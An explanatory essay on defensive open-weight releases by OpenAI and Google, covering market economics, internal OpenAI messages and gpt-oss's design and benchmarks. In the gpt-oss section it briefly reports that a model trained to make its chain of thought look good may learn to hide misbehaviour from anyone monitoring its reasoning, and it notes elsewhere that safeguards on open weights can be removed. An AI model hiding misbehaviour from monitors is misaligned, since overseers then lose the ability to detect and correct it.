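# Defensive open-weight releases by leading AI companies: gpt-oss and Gemma

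## Open-weight models and the spoiler strategy

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Most of the strongest language models are closed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the parameters of their best models on their own servers and sell access to the models. But OpenAI and Google also give some weaker models away. Google has released Gemma models since February 2024, and OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025. A company does not usually give away a cheaper version of what it sells, and one explanation for these releases is that they are defensive. Since 2022, companies that trail the leaders have been giving away models good enough to win users and developers whom the leaders wanted to keep. On this view, Google and OpenAI released Gemma and gpt-oss in response.

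### What a download gives

A large language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, compares them to dials that an algorithm adjusts during training until the system predicts text well. Their final values hold much of what the model has learned. A company that sells a closed model keeps the weights to itself and lets customers use the model through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send text and receive the model's answer. API customers usually pay by the token, which is a word or part of one.

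Someone who has a model's weights can run it on their own machines, so confidential documents never leave the building. They can also fine-tune it, which means changing the weights by continuing the training on their own data. Some closed sellers offer fine-tuning too, but they decide what to allow. Someone with the weights can also host the model and sell access to it, or train its safeguards away. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the ease of removing safeguards among the distinct risks of open-weight models, and also lists benefits such as independent safety research and wider access. An API seller can retire a model or close an account, but a release of weights is irreversible, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes.

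The largest open-weight models are hard to run on one's own hardware. The weights of Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released in July 2026, fill 1.56 terabytes, and Moonshot recommends running them on 64 or more linked AI chips. Few people own such a machine, so most would pay a hosting company to run the model for them, even if the weights are free.

People often call these models open source, but most don't meet the Open Source Initiative's standard definition, which requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system (quoted in Foster (2025), *Openness in AI and downstream governance*). Most releases don't fully allow study because laboratories typically publish the weights without a clear account of the training data or the code that produced them. For that reason, Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, prefers "open weight". The analyst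 firm RedMonk reserves that term for models with restrictive licences and calls the rest "fully open", but most writers use "open weight" for any model whose weights they can download.

The licence determines what a downloader may lawfully do with the model. A permissive licence allows nearly any use, including commercial use, and requires little more than credit. The usual example is Apache 2.0, a software licence that OpenAI chose for gpt-oss. It lets a company alter the model, build it into a paid product or host it for others without paying a fee or publishing its changes. A company that redistributes the model must include the licence and existing notices and mark the files it changed. Apache 2.0 also grants rights to the contributors' patents, but a user who sues over patents in the work loses those rights.

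A custom licence is one the developer writes for itself. Foster's table of major releases lists Meta's Llama as free for companies with fewer than 700 million users, and Alibaba's Qwen1.5 as free for those with fewer than 100 million. These limits don't affect small firms, but they can matter a great deal to a giant competitor.

Both licences also barred distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends many prompts to a stronger model and trains a weaker one to reproduce the answers. This costs far less than developing the same skill from scratch, and it needs only the answers, so it works on closed models too. Google's first Gemma licence instead extended its own terms to models trained on Gemma's outputs. Such clauses may achieve little because, as Foster points out, the original model's developer can act only after someone has broken them.

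### Rents and the spoiler strategy

In economics, rent is the profit a seller earns because buyers have no equally good, cheaper alternative. A company with the best model, or one of the two or three best, can earn large rents.

Suppose a law firm would pay up to $10 to have the leader's model review a contract, and the computing costs the leader $1. With no alternative in sight the leader can charge close to $10 and keep almost $9. Then a rival publishes the weights of a model whose review is worth $9 to the same firm, and a hosting company offers to run it for $1. The firm now comes out $8 ahead with the free model, so it will stay with the leader only at a price of $2 or less. The leader's rent on the job drops from nearly $9 to $1, although its model is still the better one. For any one buyer,

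$$p_{\text{leader}} \le p_{\text{free}} + (v_{\text{leader}} - v_{\text{free}})$$

where *p* is what the buyer pays per job, including the computing, and *v* is what the result is worth to that buyer.

How much the leader can charge above the cost of running the free model depends mainly on how much more its own model is worth to the customer. For routine jobs such as sorting customer emails, that difference may be close to zero, so the leader can charge hardly more than that cost. For a laboratory whose project depends on the last few points of capability, the difference may be enormous and the free model irrelevant. A free model therefore reduces rents on ordinary work first, and only while it stays close behind the leading model.

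Open-weight models have stayed fairly close to the best closed models, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put less than a year ahead on prominent benchmarks. The gap also seems to be shrinking. RedMonk's *Open and Closed* (2026) found that Qwen took 18 months to reach GPT-4's level on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while open models took at most seven months to match the later GPT-4o on the older benchmarks in the report. Developers report most of these scores themselves, and some models may have seen the test questions in training, so the trend is more reliable than any single figure. In April 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis, in *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), found the best open-weight models three to six points behind the closed leaders on its index, where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then ranked first with 60.

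A laggard has little to lose by publishing its weights. It gives up whatever rent it was earning on the model, but a company with the fourth- or eighth-best model earns little, because buyers who want the best go elsewhere and the others shop on price. It has already spent the money on training, and it can still earn from the model in other ways. A People's Daily article from November 2026 lists cloud hosting, platforms for AI agents and fine-tuning services. A laggard could, for example, give up $10 million a year while costing the leaders $1 billion.

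In the spoiler strategy, a company that is behind gives a model away to reduce the profits of the competitors ahead of it. Reducing their profits doesn't by itself earn the company any money, so it needs a further reason to do this. The leaders might otherwise have spent those profits on extending their lead or entering the company's own market. Or the company might sell something that becomes more valuable as models become cheaper, such as cloud computing.

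There is decent evidence that open-weight models limit what closed models can charge, but only partly. Björkegren cites two studies that found open-weight models available at prices 70 to 90% below those of equally capable closed ones. Evidently many buyers still pay the higher price, whether for reliability, for support or because switching is a nuisance. One of the studies also found that open models' share of use in one marketplace moved with their relative price and capability, as one would expect if they limit closed models' prices.

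### How rivals took the open ground

OpenAI published the weights of GPT-1, released GPT-2 in stages because it feared misuse, and kept GPT-3 and its successors closed. Björkegren notes that some observers drew attention to the timing, since OpenAI became more secretive as its models became commercially valuable.

Stability AI, a London start-up with almost no paid business to protect, was the first prominent company to fill the gap. In August 2022 it published the weights of Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written descriptions and runs on a good home graphics card. OpenAI's rival system, DALL·E 2, was available only as an online service.

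Meta made the first move in language models, partly by accident. On 24 February 2023 it announced Llama, offering the weights to approved researchers who applied. The weights leaked on 3 March. Meta at first tried to have the copies taken down, then on 18 July released Llama 2 for anyone to download. Meta was a laggard. By RedMonk's count, Llama took 13 months to match GPT-4 on standard tests of coding and mathematics. Meta also had little to lose from open releases, because it makes its money from advertising. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in 2024 that they did not undercut its revenue because selling access to models was not its business.

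Chinese companies then took over much of the field. Alibaba, which sells cloud computing, has published successive generations of Qwen since 2023, at first under custom terms and later under nearly open-source ones. DeepSeek, a much smaller laboratory, released R1 on 20 January 2025 under the permissive MIT licence. R1 was trained to reason through a problem at length before answering, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged its performance comparable to that of leading closed models. American technology shares fell sharply a week later. DeepSeek also improved smaller versions of Qwen and Llama by distilling R1 into them, and published the resulting models. By May 2026, all 17 Chinese models in RedMonk's survey were open in one sense or the other, while 64% of the 42 American ones were closed.

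Moonshot AI came closest to the leaders. It launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on its own platform on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked K3 third overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Moonshot acknowledged in its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that K3 trailed both models. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Artificial Analysis's October scores put K3's successor behind only Claude Opus 5.5, which cost twice as much per token. Moonshot released the successor's weights in early November.

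K3's price complicates the argument that free models drag down everyone's prices. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) described K3 as priced well below the premium models and asked how long American labs could keep charging so much. Per token, K3 costs about a third as much as Fable 5, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). But the cost of a task also depends on how many tokens a model uses. Artificial Analysis measured $0.94 per task for K3, against $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $1.80 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $0.04 for DeepSeek's weaker V4 Pro. Moonshot had also raised its output price from $4 to $15 per million tokens between one generation and the next, so it seems to have some pricing power of its own.

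### Effect and intention

All of these releases put some pressure on the leaders' prices, but this does not show that the companies published their models for that purpose. Most of the companies had other sufficient reasons.

Moonshot's motives are the best documented. According to Interconnected, a technology blog, the first Kimi model was closed and so poorly received that the company opened the later ones to win attention. Moonshot is also short of chips, partly because of American export controls, and had to stop taking new subscriptions three days after K3's launch. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Krywko that publishing the weights let the company "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that other firms had already built. Moonshot therefore had good reason to let others serve its models, whatever the effect on OpenAI's margins. Foster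 suggests a broader motive, the need to build a market quickly in an industry that may be winner-take-all.

A laggard's behaviour is rarely enough to distinguish these motives. The spoiler strategy is attractive precisely because a laggard gives up little by publishing a model, so publishing is consistent with almost any motive, including the wish to be noticed. If the company had to give up a lot, damage to a competitor might be the only benefit that explained its decision.

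Licence terms are slightly more revealing, and K3's count against the spoiler reading. Price competition among hosts pushes the price of using a free model down towards the cost of computing, which reduces what the leaders can charge. Moonshot AI's licence restricts that competition by requiring any company that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million a year to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. The previous generation's licence only required large users to display the model's name. On release day, Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven providers offering K3 on the marketplace OpenRouter, most at exactly Moonshot's own price. Interconnected expects Moonshot to take a share of the hosts' revenue, and notes that US officials, who are debating restrictions on Chinese models, could regulate the contracts. DeepSeek's terms for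 R1 let any host charge as little as it liked, so if either company meant to spoil the leaders' business, it was more likely DeepSeek.

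## What makes an open release defensive

Publishing a model costs a laggard so little that its motives are hard to read. OpenAI and Google have more to lose. They sell access to models, so a free one may take customers away from their own paid service, a loss that economists call cannibalisation. They need some benefit to make up for it. If the benefit is ground that rivals' free models have taken or are about to take, the release is a counter-release. It meets three conditions:

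1. The company sells a closed model that is better than the one it gives away.
2. Rivals' free models hold ground that the company wants, or threaten ground that it has.
3. The company intends the release to take or hold that ground.

Here, "ground" means the people who use a model and build on it, whether or not they pay. A student who learns fine-tuning on Qwen pays Alibaba nothing, but may later choose Alibaba's cloud at work.

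The condition that a company must have a better closed model excludes companies that release the weights of their best models. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#22)*, sort publishers of open-weight models by their likely motives and call companies such as DeepSeek and the start-up Poolside "pure" model makers. Poolside has published the weights of its flagship and promised to keep doing so. It has no premium model to protect, so its release can't be defensive in this sense.

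Alibaba's case is less clear. It publishes Qwen but also sells closed models, and Brand and Lambert think it uses the free models to attract customers to the paid ones. That would give Alibaba a reason to release Qwen even if no rival released open models. Alibaba also trails the leaders, and the term counter-release covers only releases by leaders.

It is fairly easy to tell whether rivals' free models threaten a leading company, because people at the leading companies complain about them. The day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Dean Ball, whom OpenAI had recently hired as its head of strategic futures, wrote on X that open-weight models deter investment in AI infrastructure and would end in "full AI communism". Dellinger (2026), in *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun*, thought Ball was really objecting to the damage to OpenAI's revenue. Ball also claimed that Chinese laboratories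 publish their models only because the laboratories are behind and few people would pay for the models. That claim is hard to reconcile with the demand for K3.

The company's purpose is difficult to establish because few companies announce that they are giving something away to hurt a competitor. A test that doesn't depend on their announcements is useful.

### The counterfactual test

The test is whether the company would have released this model, at this time, if its rivals had not existed. The answer may differ for the model and the timing. Suppose a company plans to publish a small model for researchers next spring, but publishes a larger one this autumn after a rival's free model becomes popular. It would have released something anyway, so the rival explains only the size and the date.

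A release can also pass the test without being defensive. Suppose a company earns $50 million a year from a small closed model and expects to lose $40 million of that if it publishes the weights. Publishing would bring goodwill and easier hiring worth $15 million, so it keeps them private. Then a rival gives away an equally good model, and the company's revenue from its own falls to $10 million even if it doesn't publish. Publishing now costs at most $10 million and still brings $15 million in benefits, so the company publishes. The rival caused the release, but the company published because its model had lost most of its value, not because it was trying to win anyone back.

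Conversely, a company may badly want to hurt a rival but have enough other reasons to publish anyway. The test excludes this release because the rival made no difference to what the company did, so calling the release defensive would not explain why the company published.

The test therefore rules out some releases and leaves the rest as candidates. Applying it requires knowing what a company would gain from publishing if it had no rivals.

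### Reasons that need no rival

Recruitment is one such gain, as OpenAI's early correspondence shows. In December 2015 Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI with Sam Altman and others, wrote of its launch announcement that the "whole point of this release is to attract top talent". A month later Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, objected to the founders' praise of open-source AI, calling the approach dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, told Musk that it would make sense to become less open as AI advanced, but that sharing everything was right for now "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup". The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) summarises these exchanges.

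TheWrap's *After Elon Musk's Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* concluded that OpenAI's openness was mostly a recruiting tactic. That goes a little further than Sutskever did. Writing years before OpenAI had any large language model to give away, he gave recruitment as a reason for sharing research early on.

A laggard does give something up when it publishes its methods, if the leader can make better use of them. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, warned Musk that an organisation unable to compete with Google might only help Google by working in the open, because Google could copy any advance and use it at scale.

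Companies also publish models because outsiders improve them. After Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, two engineers with no ties to the inventors of Dreambooth, a technique for teaching such a model new subjects, did most of the work of reducing the memory Dreambooth required. By 8 October 2022 it needed only 8 gigabytes, which many home graphics cards have, according to Latent Space's *How Open Source is eating AI*. Brand and Lambert describe a similar exchange among today's laboratories, which reuse the training methods, architectures and data from one another's open releases. A company that shares its work this way earns some goodwill among researchers, who may later work for it or build on its designs.

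Some companies can publish their models' weights without hurting their business, because customers pay for the product around the model. JetBrains, which makes tools for programmers, and the photo-editing company Photoroom train small specialised models for their own products. Brand and Lambert think such companies do this partly to avoid depending on closed suppliers.

The need to keep data on site is a more ambiguous reason for an open release. A hospital or a bank may be unable to send its records to someone else's servers, so an API seller earns nothing from it and loses no sales by publishing a model it can run itself. Such a model needn't be small. Command A+, which the Canadian company Cohere released in 2026, has 218 billion parameters, and a compressed version runs on one Nvidia B200 data-centre chip. A leader might publish a model for these customers even if it had no rivals. But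 it could also charge them for a private installation, which is harder to sell when they can use a Qwen model for free. If the leader gives up on charging and publishes weights so that the hospital won't settle on Qwen, the release is defensive. A company that gives "customers with sensitive data" as its reason for publishing may therefore be acting defensively or not.

### Responses and pre-emptive releases

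A company makes a responsive release to win back users who have adopted a rival's free model. It makes a pre-emptive release before the rival's model exists, in the hope that the rival will decide not to make one.

Timing is weak evidence that a release responds to a competitor's, because labs now publish models so often that nearly every release follows another lab's by a few weeks. A close match between the models, such as the same size and the same target hardware, would be better evidence.

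A pre-emptive release is even harder to identify as defensive. If it succeeds, the rival's model never appears, so the company seems to have given its own model away unprovoked. Economists face a similar problem with limit pricing, in which an established seller keeps its price low enough that newcomers expect no profit. To an outsider, the low price could just as easily result from low costs or generosity.

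A response is aimed at users, but a pre-emptive release may mainly influence investors. Suppose a start-up wants $20 million to train and publish a model, hoping to earn money later from support and hosting. If a famous laboratory already offers an equally capable model for free, investors will ask why anyone would choose the start-up's, and may decline to fund it before users ever have a choice. Neither the dates nor the model would reveal such a plan, so the best evidence is what the people involved wrote to one another.

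### OpenAI's messages of 2022

In OpenAI's case, some of those messages are public because Musk sued the company in February 2024, accusing its leaders of abandoning the non-profit mission he had funded. The court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence in January 2026 (Heath, 2026, *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams*), and more became public at the trial that spring.

On 1 October 2022, about six weeks after the release of Stable Diffusion, Altman wrote to OpenAI's board about open source. In the passage that Willison (2026) reproduced from the trial evidence, Altman proposed creating a language model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that would run on consumer hardware, and releasing it soon, "before Stability or someone else does". He wrote that this discourages others from publishing similarly powerful models and "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded".

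A release on these terms would have met all the conditions for a counter-release. OpenAI was selling GPT-3 through its API and already had a much better model, GPT-4, which the board saw demonstrated that summer, according to testimony by Helen Toner, then a board member. Stability had shown how quickly a free model could attract developers. Altman stated the purpose himself. He also chose a capability that OpenAI had first offered more than two years earlier, which would have limited the loss of API sales.

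Altman tried to starve competitors of money in another way too. OpenAI's leadership was discussing, also in October 2022, how to respond to Inflection, a rival laboratory co-founded by Reid Hoffman, an early investor in OpenAI. Altman wrote that OpenAI now had the leverage to ask new investors for a "soft promise" not to back competitors. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, planned to ask Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, whether he would invest on that condition. Altman evidently meant the email's remark about funding as more than an argument to win over the board.

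Sutskever and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, discussed Stability by text in the same year. Sutskever worried that OpenAI was treating open source as a side show and "not going far enough to really hurt stability". Murati wanted to get OpenAI's technology to as many developers as possible, which she thought would let the company set standards and, in the long run, "maximize our chance of maintaining lead, reducing competition". But she wrote that it was "not in line at all with my motivations" to get a model out within weeks, at any cost, because Stability was about to publish a similar one.

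Murati's position shows why the counterfactual test includes timing. She also wanted to reduce competition, so her purpose was partly defensive. But she would have wanted a release on her own schedule, whatever Stability did next, whereas Sutskever's complaint was about Stability in particular.

Private messages like these are better evidence of motive than a press release. Altman, Sutskever and Murati wrote them to colleagues more than a year before Musk sued, and the officers of a company under a non-profit board had no obvious reason to pretend they wanted to hurt a competitor. Altman gave a more flattering account in public in 2025, when he said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on releasing weights, a remark Willison also quoted.

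The messages still have limits as evidence. Lawyers selected them from a far larger record, and the texts are a few lines from longer conversations. Altman was asking a board for support, and people who want approval tend to list every argument they can think of. More importantly, OpenAI did not carry out the plan. It released ChatGPT that November and published no open-weight language model until gpt-oss, almost three years later. The email is good evidence that Altman wanted a pre-emptive release in October 2022, but weak evidence about why OpenAI published a different model in 2025, when DeepSeek and Qwen were already established. It is no evidence that the 2022 plan would have deterred anyone.

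The trial did not settle why OpenAI wanted to publish a model either. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, but those claims concerned OpenAI's founding promises and its turn to profit, so the court did not need to decide the company's reasons for publishing.

Ball's 2026 complaint and Altman's proposal both assume that free models discourage investment. Altman expected a free model to discourage investors from backing new laboratories, while Ball thought free models were discouraging investment in AI infrastructure generally, presumably including OpenAI's.

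### Nvidia and the complement argument

Nvidia makes the chips that most large AI models run on, and it publishes a family of open-weight models called Nemotron. The largest in mid-2026, Nemotron 3 Ultra, has 550 billion parameters, and Nvidia released most of its training data too. Nvidia can afford this because it profits when other people use models, including ones it didn't make.

Joel Spolsky, a programmer who later co-founded Stack Overflow, described the general principle in his blog post *Strategy Letter V* (2002). Two products are complements if people usually buy them together, such as flights to a resort and rooms in its hotels. When flights get cheaper, more people come and the hotels can charge more. A company therefore wants its complements to sell at the commodity price, the low price that results when many competitors offer indistinguishable goods. This advice became a slogan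 among software companies, "commoditize your complements". Spolsky used the principle to explain why IBM, which was turning into a consulting company, spent millions on free software. Clients who paid less for software needed consultants more and had more money to hire them.

For Nvidia, models are the complement to its chips. Suppose a project is worth $100,000 to a manufacturer but needs $60,000 of chip time and a $50,000 model licence. The manufacturer will drop the project. If an equally good model is free, it will go ahead and spend the $60,000 on chips.

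*Laws of Tech*, a later elaboration of Spolsky's idea, adds that a company dominating one layer of an industry wants enough competition in the neighbouring layer to prevent a monopoly there. If three model companies bought most of the world's AI chips, they could bargain hard with Nvidia or design their own chips, as Google already does, whereas thousands of smaller firms running free models could do neither.

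Nemotron is therefore not a counter-release. Nvidia earns its money from chips, has no better closed model to protect, and gains from a popular free model even if Alibaba made it. Under the counterfactual test, Nvidia would probably have more reason to publish Nemotron if the Chinese free models did not exist, because good free models would be scarce and the models customers run on its chips would be expensive.

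Nvidia's releases could become defensive if the most popular free models ran best on another company's chips, though Nvidia would be defending its hardware sales. If Ball is right that free models deter investment, Nvidia's releases are also hurting some of its largest customers. It presumably expects the additional users to be worth more.

Giving models away is riskier for a leader than for Nvidia, because the leader sells models. Spolsky mocked the computer maker Sun for a similar mistake in promoting Java, which let the same program run on any company's machines and so made Sun's own easier to replace. A leader can limit this risk by giving away only a weaker model. Some leaders also sell complements to their models. Google, for example, sells cloud computing, which may be one of its several reasons for publishing Gemma.

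Netscape is the closest of Spolsky's examples to a counter-release. It gave away its web browser to sell server software, and then Microsoft made Internet Explorer free too. Netscape responded by publishing its browser's source code, which Spolsky called "a preemptive move". If Microsoft had the only browser that anyone used, even a free one, it could recover the money elsewhere, for example by raising the price of Windows. A leading AI company might reason the same way about free models, fearing both their low price and the prospect that a single rival will control the free models everyone builds on.

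But Spolsky also wrote that Netscape's managers may not have known what they were doing, and that the programmers who pushed for the release may have hit on a sensible strategy by accident. An AI company's release may likewise fit a strategy that nobody at the company had in mind.

### Thinking Machines, xAI and Meta

Murati later left OpenAI and founded Thinking Machines, which released the open-weight model Inkling. In 2022 she had wanted OpenAI to court independent developers, and her own company depends on them because it sells Tinker, a service for fine-tuning open-weight models. Free models increase demand for Tinker, much as they do for Nvidia's chips. Inkling competes with Qwen for developers, so it meets the condition about rivals' ground. But Thinking Machines has no better closed model whose sales it needs to defend, and unless it starts selling one, Inkling belongs in the same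 category as Nemotron.

xAI, Musk's own AI company, does sell better models than the ones it gives away. It published the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024 and those of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, by which time it had moved its paying customers to newer versions. At the trial OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk whether xAI had made its advanced versions of Grok open source. "No, but it will," he answered, according to the trial blog *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*.

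xAI's open releases seem to lack a defensive purpose. A company that wanted to win developers back from DeepSeek or Qwen would offer them a competitive model, and by August 2025 Grok 2.5 was well behind both. Grok-1, with 314 billion parameters, was also far too large to run on an ordinary computer. Musk had a more obvious motive. He had sued OpenAI for abandoning openness less than three weeks before xAI published Grok-1, so keeping every version of Grok closed would have been embarrassing. A habit of publishing old models also fails the counterfactual test, because the release date depends on when the company's next model is ready. A release would count as defensive if xAI published a current model shortly after a strong Chinese release.

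Meta moved in the other direction. When it released Llama, it was behind its rivals and had no better closed model to protect, and the release was possibly also a spoiler. In 2026 Meta launched a new model, Muse Spark, without publishing the weights. This fits the view that companies publish weights when they have little rent to lose and stop when they have something worth keeping. It fits the complement argument less well, because Meta still earned its money from advertising, so cheap models should have been as useful to it as before. Brand and Lambert consider Meta's motives in the Llama period less clear than Nvidia's, and note that those motives "ultimately did not hold".

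Meta's change of course also means that one can classify releases but not companies. If Meta sold access to Muse Spark and published a weaker model to draw developers away from Qwen, that model would be a counter-release, even though no version of Llama was one.

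## gpt-oss: what OpenAI released and what it kept back

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of language models named gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b for their approximate size in billions of parameters. They were OpenAI's first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Altman had proposed a free model to OpenAI's board in 2022, but the company never published it. By the time gpt-oss came out, many of the developers he had hoped to reach first were already building on DeepSeek and Qwen.

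### From a Reddit answer to a release

On 31 January 2025, eleven days after DeepSeek released R1, someone asked Altman during a Reddit Q&A whether OpenAI would consider publishing model weights. His reply became famous for the phrase "on the wrong side of history", but he called this his personal view, said that "not everyone at OpenAI shares this view", and added that a new open-source strategy was not the company's highest priority (Willison, 2025). In the same session he conceded that OpenAI would keep "less of a lead" than in previous years, according to Thurrott's *Sam Altman Discusses DeepSeek and its Impact on OpenAI*.

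The priority changed quickly. In February Altman asked on X whether people would prefer an open model as good as o3-mini, OpenAI's small reasoning model, or one that could run on a phone. Digitimes reported that 53.9% chose the o3-mini option. On 31 March he announced that OpenAI would publish a model within months. He also promised not to do "anything silly" like barring services with more than 700 million users, a dig at Meta's Llama licence.

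OpenAI then postponed the release twice. On 10 June Altman moved it to later in the summer because the research team had done something "unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is delaying its next model* (2025). A month later, a week before the planned launch, he postponed it again to run more safety tests and gave no new date. Aidan Clark, a research leader at OpenAI, explained, "This one can't be deprecated", meaning retired, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

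OpenAI released the gpt-oss models on 5 August and GPT-5, its new closed flagship, two days later. Two weeks after that, DeepSeek published V3.1, an open-weight model that matched GPT-5 on some benchmarks, according to Goldman (2025) in *China’s DeepSeek quietly releases an open-source rival to GPT-5*.

### The reasons OpenAI gave

In the spring, OpenAI talked mostly about its customers. In a post that Willison quoted, its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, wrote that start-ups and developers wanted to fine-tune models, run them on their own premises and keep full control of their data. *Why OpenAI caved to open-source* (Goldman, 2025) cites Naveen Rao of the data company Databricks, who gave the example of a manufacturer that wants AI inside factory machines with no internet connection. Like the hospital that can't send its records out, such a customer couldn't use the API, so giving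 it an open model takes no business from the API, with or without competition from DeepSeek and Alibaba.

Altman gave a different reason once the models were out. He told reporters at a dinner in August that without an American release the world would have been "mostly built on Chinese open-source models". He said this factor in the decision "wasn't the only one, but that loomed large".

Altman's statement is slightly weaker evidence because he made it after the event, and because protecting the world from Chinese AI is a more attractive motive than protecting OpenAI's market. But the dates support him. Publishing weights was a low priority at OpenAI in late January, and by the end of March, while the industry was focused on R1, it was a public commitment. The 2022 email shows that Altman had wanted an open model long before R1, so OpenAI might have published something eventually, but it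 seems very unlikely that it would have done so in 2025, or with a reasoning model, without R1. By the counterfactual test, gpt-oss was therefore a counter-release at least in its timing, and probably in its design.

OpenAI was reluctant to present the release as defensive at the launch. In a briefing for journalists, the company described the models as a proactive effort to give users what they wanted, and Brockman called them "complementary" to its other products. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) reported that the company declined to compare their general abilities with those of DeepSeek or Qwen, saying it would leave that to others. If OpenAI wanted to win developers from Qwen, a comparison was the obvious thing to show them, and the scores that testers published within a day suggest why it didn't offer one.

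OpenAI made the political version of the argument in *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), an essay published on the day of the release. The essay claims that the country with the most widely adopted models sets the standards others follow, and calls models a form of soft power. It says free American models would give "swing states", countries that might choose either American or Chinese technology, a reason to build on "democratic AI". OpenAI also wrote that the release fitted the White House's new AI Action Plan.

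The essay is vague about how downloading a model spreads democracy. Apache 2.0 lets an autocratic government use gpt-oss on the same terms as everyone else, and anyone with the weights can retrain the model to answer political questions differently. The essay's claim about standards is more plausible. OpenAI made gpt-oss compatible with its Responses API, the interface developers use to call its paid models, so a program written for the free model can later be moved to a paid one with few changes. This gives OpenAI an influence over software in Jakarta or Nairobi that it wouldn't have if the software ran on Qwen. It also gives OpenAI an ordinary commercial advantage, which the essay doesn't mention.

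OpenAI had previously argued against open releases, saying that Chinese companies would use its technology to improve their own models. In March, Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, tried to reconcile the two positions by writing that America needed a balance of open models to spread its influence and closed ones to protect its lead. Rao thought OpenAI was "talking out of both sides".

### How the models work

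Both models use a design called mixture of experts. A layer of gpt-oss-120b contains 128 small networks, the experts, and a router that scores all of them for each token. The model runs only the four experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, giving more weight to the better-scoring ones:

$$y = \sum_{i \in T} \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in T} e^{s_j}}\, E_i(x)$$

Here *x* is the layer's input for the token, *s* is the router's score for an expert, *E(x)* is that expert's output, and *T* is the set of four chosen experts.

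With this design, the model needs little computation for its size. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model has 116.8 billion parameters, of which 114.7 billion belong to experts. Each token uses four in every 128 experts, or about 3.6 billion of those parameters. The parts that run for every token add 1.5 billion, for a total of 5.1 billion active parameters. The smaller model has 20.9 billion parameters and uses 3.6 billion per token, choosing four in every 32 experts.

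The machine still has to hold all of the parameters in memory, because any expert may be needed for the next token. Developers often store each parameter as a 16-bit number, and stored that way gpt-oss-120b would take up about 234 gigabytes and need three high-end chips. OpenAI stored the experts' parameters in a compressed format called MXFP4, which uses 4.25 bits for each. This reduces the whole model to about 65 gigabytes, so it fits on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K3's weights are about 24 times as large as gpt-oss-120b's. The smaller gpt-oss model needs only 16 gigabytes, which a good laptop has.

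Compression rounds a model's weights, which normally reduces its accuracy somewhat. OpenAI limited this loss by compressing the weights during post-training, the later stage in which a developer teaches a model to reason, use tools and follow instructions, so the model learned those skills with the same rounded weights it would have in use.

A developer can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high with one sentence of instructions. At a higher setting, the model writes a longer chain of thought, the reasoning before its answer, which takes more time and computation. The benefit depends heavily on the task. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition exam, gpt-oss-120b scored 50.4% at low effort and 92.5% at high effort without tools. On MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, its score rose only from 85.9% to 90.0%, presumably because thinking longer doesn't help a model recall a fact it never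 learned.

Users of gpt-oss can read the whole chain of thought, whereas OpenAI shows customers of its closed reasoning models only summaries. OpenAI also avoided training the chain of thought to look good, because a model trained that way may learn to hide misbehaviour from anyone who monitors its reasoning. As a result, the reasoning can break rules that the answer follows. In an example from OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), a developer forbids the model to use the number 5 in any form, and a user asks it to count to five. The answer ends at "about 4.9", but the forbidden number appears throughout the reasoning. OpenAI advises developers not to show the reasoning to their own users.

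Training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or about $4 million if a chip rents for $2 an hour. The smaller model needed almost ten times less computing time. Altman described gpt-oss as the result of "billions of dollars of research", and the research behind it may have cost that much. But training another model of this kind cost little for a company that had just raised $40 billion, so the main cost of giving it away had to be lost sales.

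### Scores at launch

On general benchmarks, OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with its own models. The figures below are percentages at high reasoning effort. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and MMMLU is a professional human translation of MMLU into 14 languages.

| Test | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | o3-mini | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, with tools | 98.7 | 97.9 | 86.5 (no tools) | 99.5 | 98.4 |
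| GPQA Diamond, no tools | 71.5 | 80.1 | 77.0 | 81.4 | 83.3 |
| MMMLU, average | 75.7 | 81.3 | 80.7 | 85.2 | 88.8 |

The AIME row is nearly useless for ranking these models, since the smaller model beats the one six times its size. On the other two rows, gpt-oss-120b scores between o3-mini and o4-mini. On health questions, it nearly matched o3 and beat o4-mini by a wide margin.

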